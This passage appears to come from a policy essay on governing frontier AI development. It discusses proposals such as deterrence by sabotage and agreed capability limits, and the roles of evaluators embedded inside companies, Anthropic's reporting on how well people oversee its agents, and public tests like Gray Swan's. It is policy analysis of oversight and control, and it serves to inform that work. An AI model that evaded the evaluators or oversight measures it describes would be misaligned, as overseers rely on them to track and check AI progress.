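| Deterrence by sabotage | Centralised | There is no single project to threaten |
| Rules for agent markets | Distributed | One developer's internal agents never enter the market |
| Agreed capability limits | Distributed among a few large developers | A lone leader has no equal to bargain with and may check itself |

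### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these proposals require information that companies now keep private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested principles for legislation that would make some of it available. The principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include outside testing, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and evaluators who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.

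In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily begins to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations check these figures and report incidents.

These measures would be most useful on the centralised route, where a few evaluators could watch most of the progress that matters. The evaluators would need more freedom to publish their findings than METR had at Anthropic. A regulator could also receive sensitive evidence in confidence, which would protect the company's methods from rivals without letting the company decide what the government learns.

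On the distributed route, evaluators could cover the five or ten developers that can afford the largest experiments, but not the thousands of firms that adapt their models. Public tests like Gray Swan's are more practical for those firms, because anyone can run them on a released model without the developer's permission. These tests would not cover unreleased models, and they happen too late to stop an open-weight model from spreading.
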